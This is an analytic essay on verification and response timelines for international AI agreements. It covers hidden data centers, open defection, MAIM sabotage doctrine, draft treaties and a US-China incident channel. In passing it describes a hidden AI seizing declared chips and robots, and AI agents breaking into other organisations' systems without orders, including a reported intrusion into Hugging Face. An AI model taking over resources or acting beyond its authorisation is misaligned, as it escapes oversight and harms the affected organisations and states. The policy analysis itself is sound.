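A critic of the scenario thinks most AI chips break after about five years of use. If half of the remaining chips in a hidden cluster failed every five years and nobody replaced them, the cluster's total work would equal 7.2 years at its original capacity. A project that needed ten years at that capacity would never finish without better algorithms or new chips.

The failure rate is uncertain. IFP reports that past generations of chips stayed in use for frontier training for roughly four years, but developers retired them because better ones were available, and a hidden project might have to keep using old ones. Repairs could also expose the project, because technicians could talk and shipments of spare parts could attract attention. Parshall estimates one hands-on repair a year for every 16 chips, or about 85 a day for 500,000 chips.

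#### Objections to the whole picture

Some critics think the decade is implausible whatever the hidden project does. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses to the plan, argues that a world with millions of AI systems as able as top experts would produce superintelligence within a few years. A reply points out that research on declared chips would be tightly regulated and open to view. If the monitoring works, that answers the worry about declared sites, but a hidden project would also have expert-level AI workers and would not be regulated.

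The critic who trusted espionage also raises the opposite objection, that a hidden team with a superior model would still have to build factories, robots or weapons to turn it into power, and satellites could see those. This would add lead time after the model was finished. But under *Plan A* the world would be full of declared chips and robots that such a model might take over. Control of 3% of the 200 million H100e would give the hidden project 6 million, twelve times what it started with.

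### When a party defects openly

A state can openly break the limits by expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips for whatever it likes. The detection delay is then zero, and other governments have little left to confirm. North Korea did the nuclear equivalent in December 2002, when it ordered IAEA inspectors out and prepared to restart its plutonium program. Other governments knew immediately and had almost four years to respond before North Korea's first nuclear test.

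Declared AI chips would leave much less time, because the machines already exist and only the software has to change. A party with 10 million H100e could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about three days.

Davidson's "dry tinder" objection is that *Plan A* makes this danger worse every year. The plan holds back software while the stock of chips grows, by a factor of about 100 by 2033 and another 100 by 2040. Using the AI Futures Project's own estimate of a fivefold speed-up for each tenfold increase in compute, Davidson calculates what would happen if the deal collapsed:

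| Deal collapses in | Increase in compute | Speed-up | Time for a burst of AI progress that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | None | None | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100-fold | 25-fold | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | About 600-fold | Less than a day |

If governments need 30 days to respond, they would act about 15 days too late in 2033, even though they learn of the violation at once. A defector could also use years' worth of published algorithms that the agreement prohibits almost immediately. More countries and companies would have enough chips to attempt a violation.

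*Plan A* proposes letting each side quickly destroy or switch off the other's data centers. Davidson doubts that this would be fast enough if a party first cheated quietly at its declared sites, since even a few days' delay in detection could let it finish. The party could also copy its models elsewhere before losing the buildings. One commenter on the scenario thinks quiet cheating is more likely than an open break, because states have more often chosen deniable interference. The commenter wants numerical limits on how much forbidden research could pass through monitored channels, comparable to the plan's figures for counting chips.

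Davidson considers the tinder a small drawback of the plan if uncontrolled AI development would almost certainly end in disaster anyway. It is a large drawback if a chip shortage would otherwise have kept AI progress slow, because the plan would then have created the danger.

Davidson leans toward the opposite design, which limits chips first and lets software advance slowly. If the agreement collapsed, this design would leave more time. But better software, unlike chips, leaks to hidden projects, so the design would also shorten a hidden project's breakout time. Davidson's alternative therefore gives more warning of open defection than *Plan A* does, but less warning of secret cheating. Davidson would start with limits on chips partly because governments could relax those limits later but would find it hard to destroy chips that had become valuable.

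### Six kinds of warning compared

The nuclear and missile figures below come from decades of operation, while the AI figures depend on assumptions and small trials. The AI figure for a hidden data center changes if any guess in the worked case changes.

| Event | First signature | Detection delay | Lead time | Main source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test | Seismic waves | Minutes | None before the test; often months or years before a deployed warhead | Earthquakes and mining blasts |
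| Missile launch | Infrared light from the exhaust | About 1 minute | About 29 minutes for an intercontinental missile, 11 for one from a nearby submarine | Computer faults, sunlit clouds and research rockets |
| Diversion of nuclear material | A shortfall in the accounts | Up to a month for plutonium metal under the IAEA's goal | As little as minus 20 days | Measurement error |
| Hidden data center | Construction, cooling equipment or an informant's report | One year at the median, if exposure has a 50% chance per year | About 8 months in the worked case; none for the third of such projects that stay hidden | Ordinary data centers, cryptocurrency mines and factories |
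| Forbidden run at a declared site | A change in power use, or a gap in the company's logs | Seconds with a sensor tested in the laboratory; two weeks or more with logs | Nearly the whole run with the sensor; at most 3 days of a 17-day run with logs | Software updates and clerical errors |
| Cyberattack | Scanning, or unusual activity inside the victim's network | 14 days at the median; 122 for espionage | Often none; possibly years if the intruder is waiting for a crisis | Legitimate users and security researchers |

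## Deciding what to do with the warning

A state that is thinking of cheating has to consider what other governments will do if they find out. The American strategist Fred Iklé made this point in *After Detection – What?* (1961), when the arms control debate centered on how to catch violations of a nuclear test ban. He argued that even a very high chance of detection will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". In an earlier RAND Corporation study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he had considered four consequences that a violator might fear: world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further.

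*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) reports that Iklé expected little from world opinion because he thought people would soon forget a violation. He also doubted that an injured government would keep up sanctions that interfered with policies it cared about more. Military measures that merely restored the balance would not deter much either, because a cheat could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". Iklé therefore wanted governments to show that they would do more than restore the balance, for example by accepting a larger military budget and a harder arms competition.

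A simple inequality captures the argument. Let *G* be the violator's gain if nobody responds, *p* the chance of detection, and *q* the chance that detection leads to a response. The response cancels the gain and adds a penalty, *P*. Cheating is a losing bet only if

*pqP* > (1 − *pq*)*G*

If the response only restores the balance, the penalty *P* is zero and a cheater gains on average unless detection and response are both certain. With a 90% chance of detection and a certain response, the penalty must exceed 11% of the gain to deter cheating. If only half of those detections lead to a response, it must exceed 122% of the gain, and perfect detection would lower that only to 100%. A government in that position would gain more from making its response credible than from buying better sensors.

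Roberts found that governments had built many more tools for enforcing agreements since 1961. He reported that an American negotiator credited sanctions with helping to influence North Korea in the nuclear crisis of the 1990s. But states often stay out of a dispute when the violation does not threaten them. Middle Eastern governments did little about North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments did little about Iraq's. The United States has also had trouble convincing its allies. In the 1980s, many rejected its claim that the Soviet Union and its partners had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts added that some governments may find it easier to dispute the evidence than to act on it.

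Roberts thought that enforcement would depend on cooperation among the major powers in the UN Security Council. The Council would be little help if the suspect were the United States or China, since each can veto its resolutions, so the main penalties under an AI agreement would have to come from the other party and its allies.

### Minutes, days and months

The usable margin, which is the time left after confirmation and response, depends on which response a government chooses. Some responses take minutes to carry out, and others take years:

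| Time available | Possible responses | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Launch missiles, send people to shelters, disconnect a network | Written plans, trained crews and authority to act |
| Days | Consult allies, question the other government, install emergency patches, cut off access to rented chips | Contacts, working patches and legal powers |
| Months | Inspect sites, negotiate, impose sanctions, start a matching build-up | Agreed procedures, and evidence that other countries will accept |

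A quick response can still fail. The Security Council quickly imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test, but North Korea went on to carry out five more.

Matching a rival's build-up can also be slow. In the worked example of a hidden data center, a typical alarm gave about eight months of lead time. That is enough to convert a factory, as xAI did in Memphis, but not to build a campus like Huawei's at Horinger. A government that wants this option has to keep spare buildings, power and chips, and the rival may see those preparations as a build-up.

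### Launch on warning

Governments have made their most elaborate plans for the warnings that give them the least time. Under one such plan, launch on warning, a government fires nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. Silos are fixed and an attacker knows where they are, so a government that waits for the first explosion may lose the missiles inside. Launching lets it use those missiles to retaliate, but it does not stop the incoming warheads, and nobody can recall the missiles after launch.

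In the earlier example of an intercontinental attack, officers have 18 minutes left when radar confirms the satellite alarm. A head of government cannot work out a nuclear strategy in that time. Planners therefore make most of the decisions years ahead, including which targets each option covers, who may give the order and what counts as confirmation. When an alarm comes, the leader picks one of the planned options or rejects them all. If the planners did not foresee something, such as a research rocket that looks like a missile, the people on duty have very little time to correct the plan.

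Thomas Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966), in a passage that the blog Isegoria reproduces, that a force that can react within fifteen minutes may deter an attack but leaves leaders with "an awful choice" when the warning is uncertain. Submarines and mobile missiles can survive an attack, so leaders don't have to launch them on an ambiguous alarm. Schelling called warning time and survivability partial substitutes, which also compete for the same money.

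The same substitution is possible outside nuclear strategy. A bank that has moved to quantum-resistant encryption has less need to know whether a rival can break the old kind. An electricity company that can run its grid by hand can manage with a later warning of a cyberattack. A substitute for warning of a rival's superintelligence is harder to find, because nobody knows what would protect a country against one.

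### When to wait for confirmation

Suppose a government suspects that a rival's data center is training a forbidden model. A violation that nobody stops would cost the government 100 units of harm. An attack on the site would cost 40, through retaliation and lost trust, whether or not the suspicion is right. For simplicity, assume that the attack always works and that further investigation always gives the correct answer. The probabilities below come from the earlier examples of satellite searches and combined signals:

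| Chance that the alarm is real | Expected cost of attacking now | Expected cost of waiting, if confirmation comes in time | Expected cost of waiting, if it comes too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (one satellite signature) | 40 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 17% (steady power use) | 40 | 6.8 | 17 |
| 42% (two independent signatures) | 40 | 16.8 | 42 |
| 86% (steady power use and customs records) | 40 | 34.4 | 86 |

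If confirmation comes in time, waiting has the lower expected loss in every row, because the government attacks only when the violation is real. If confirmation comes too late, attacking has the lower expected loss once the alarm has more than a 40% chance of being real. Extra lead time therefore helps leaders even when it brings no new evidence at first, because they can wait for confirmation before deciding whether to attack.

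The 40% threshold is the cost of the attack divided by the harm it prevents. If sabotage only delayed the project and prevented half the harm, the threshold would rise to 80%. For an inspection demand that cost 2 units and also prevented half the harm, the threshold would be 4%. Low-cost, reversible responses can therefore start on weak evidence, while an attack should require strong evidence.

The more harm leaders fear, the less certainty they require before attacking. If they believe that a rival's superintelligence would do them 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, an attack seems worthwhile when the warning has a 4% chance of being correct, roughly the reliability of a single satellite signature. Most of the sites they attacked on such evidence would not contain a violation. Launch on warning should require near certainty, because launching prevents little of the harm from a real attack,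 and launching on a false alarm starts a war.

In spring 2026, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly suggested it was carrying material for a nuclear weapons program, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report again. They found that AI had written at least part of it and that the claim came from a chatbot's mistaken answer. The report would have been easy to check, and officers usually have hours or days to do so when a ship is at sea, so they did not need to rush.

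### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

The best-known proposal for responding to a rival's AI project relies mainly on the threat of sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack.

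Under the proposal, a state could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centers, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. To make accidents and civilian deaths less likely, the proposal includes building data centers away from cities, keeping communication open and developing ways to tell a dangerous project from ordinary AI services. Hendrycks has suggested drawing a red line at a large group of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement, which the proposal calls an intelligence recursion.

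Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that neither country could reliably see the other approaching this line. Chips and data centers are visible but may be poor guides to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. The United States might also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. If each side also fears that the other is about to attack, it has a reason to strike first. Preventing such mistakes would require spying, which could cause other mistakes because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal its methods too.

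An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute also doubts that great powers could identify the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that automated research is about the last point at which anyone could react. A developer could also approach that point in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. The Modern War Institute essay also considers the plan circular, because a state would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections but would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

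MIRI also questions whether sabotage can stop a project at all. A developer can restore a corrupted training run from a saved version, and someone can switch off the power before malicious software reaches every chip. Even Stuxnet, a successful attack, probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges within its reach. In the essay's tabletop exercises, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides without halting either. A few games are weak evidence about real governments, but if sabotage only delays a project, the table's threshold for attacking rises.

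In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also say deterrence doesn't need a precise line. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. If states need an earlier line, they can negotiate one, and limited sabotage can signal to a rival that it is getting close.

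The disagreement about speed matters most. The earlier examples allowed 60 days for confirmation and response. If a recursion takes six months and monitors detect it after two, that leaves a margin of two months. If it takes two weeks, even an alarm on the first day is too late. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that frightened states would consider sabotage without any published doctrine. But that doesn't show that announcing the threat makes states safer, and a state that expects sabotage has more reason to hide and protect its project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such hardening would be costly and would reveal hostile intent, but it would reveal intent only if a rival could observe it.

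MIRI's alternative is to set the limit much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. A verifier can see more of both, and an alarm comes long before anyone has a dangerous model. The drawback is that countries would give up or delay many benefits of advanced AI.

### Enforcement ladders in treaties

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, proposes such early limits. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval for runs above 10²², and forbid clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A party that seized 10,000 H100s at a declared site could reach it in three days, although that run would still be far smaller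 than today's frontier runs.

Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, members could use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher was more explicit, listing the destruction of infrastructure as a possible measure. The draft accepts a fairly short breakout time to keep existing AI services. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the parties dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild.

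The milder consequences that Daley suggests, closer inspection and the loss of market access, suit ambiguous evidence because governments can reverse them if the alarm proves false. But they work best against a state that values the agreement and wants to keep trading. Against a government set on permanent dominance, they need to be backed by stronger measures. The draft treaty includes such measures, but the strongest could start the war that an agreement is supposed to make less likely.

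Either ladder can be too slow if governments climb it one step at a time. If a coalition allows 30 days for each step, the 58-day run from the worked case would finish during the second step, even if the coalition detected it on the first day. The parties could agree in advance that some violations, such as expelling inspectors from a large site, lead directly to a higher step. Like missile crews, they would then be relying on a plan made beforehand, and they would need equally careful rules for what counts as proof.

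The draft treaty puts an executive council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. That could work if the suspect were a third country. If the suspect were the United States or China, the council would probably deadlock, and the other country would have to decide alone whether to respond.

### Warning each other without a cap

Rivals can also reduce the danger of a mistaken response by warning each other, without limiting AI. Daley calls reciprocal warning a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities, because both sides continue development and gain only a lower risk of surprise. It appeals most to governments that don't expect a short lead to become permanent. A leader that does expect this loses part of its advantage by giving warning.

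In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that might affect national security. TechSpot reported at the time that nobody had said which agencies would run the system or what would trigger an alert. The summit in Washington that week ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). But the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to set up a communication channel for incidents.

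The American statement refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the two texts may well mean the same thing, but it is still unclear which incidents count.

EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that on November 10 Bessent described the channel as a plan for rapid warnings about serious incidents. A week later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). American and Chinese security experts have separately called for a military hotline, so that neither side mistakes an AI accident for an attack. As of late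 September, neither government had publicly endorsed the idea.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, regards these arrangements as confidence-building measures meant to prevent accidental escalation. They aren't arms control, since they don't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and they include no verification or enforcement. Lonergan sees both governments as sharing an interest in them, because both worry about how AI might affect decisions on nuclear weapons. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation.

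The channel would help mainly by shortening the time needed to confirm what happened. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company without anyone's orders, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese investigators might need weeks to trace the intrusion and could still conclude that Washington had ordered it. A call on the first day would give them an explanation before they chose a response. The company would have to notice the intrusion quickly and tell its government, and the official who took the call in Beijing would have to reach the people handling the incident. Norway gave notice of its 1995 rocket launch, for example, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews.

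A state could also describe a deliberate attack as an accident. A message claiming an accident is therefore weak evidence on its own, since a guilty government would be almost as likely to send it as an innocent one. Logs that the victim can check against its own records, or help with shutting down the agents, would be more convincing. The two sides could practice these exchanges on minor incidents first, where a misunderstanding would do less harm.

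### How much time restraint adds

AI companies can lengthen lead time by slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced two such steps at Anthropic in November 2026. The company delayed pretraining, the main and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models.

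Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay to dangerous capabilities is much smaller, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of this delay and of two waiting periods. The longer waiting period is one that Amodei proposes as law:

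| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Every new model waits 14 days before use in AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Every new model waits 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |

The training delay probably has so little effect in the model because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the later run can use whatever researchers have learned by January. A waiting period applies again to each new AI model and directly slows the use of AI to build better AI. These estimates are highly uncertain. Lifland thinks the 2 to 3 day figure is slightly too low, and the estimate for the longest wait generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

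Outsiders also have trouble telling whether an announced pause really delays training. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Outsiders could not tell from satellite images or power readings, because the data center may be equally busy in either case. Evaluators with access to the company's plans and job records could tell, and Anthropic already has METR staff with such access.

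Amodei and Lifland disagree about how far restraint should go. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then to seek an international agreement. The size of the American lead limits what one country can do alone. Amodei estimates that the lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, while Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small.

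A waiting period can also give evaluators and governments time to act on what they find in a new model. A 14-day wait covers less than a quarter of the 60 days assumed above for confirmation and response. A wait of 60 to 90 days covers all of it, provided testing starts on the first day and someone has the power to extend the wait. Amodei's proposed law would give that power to a qualified government agency.
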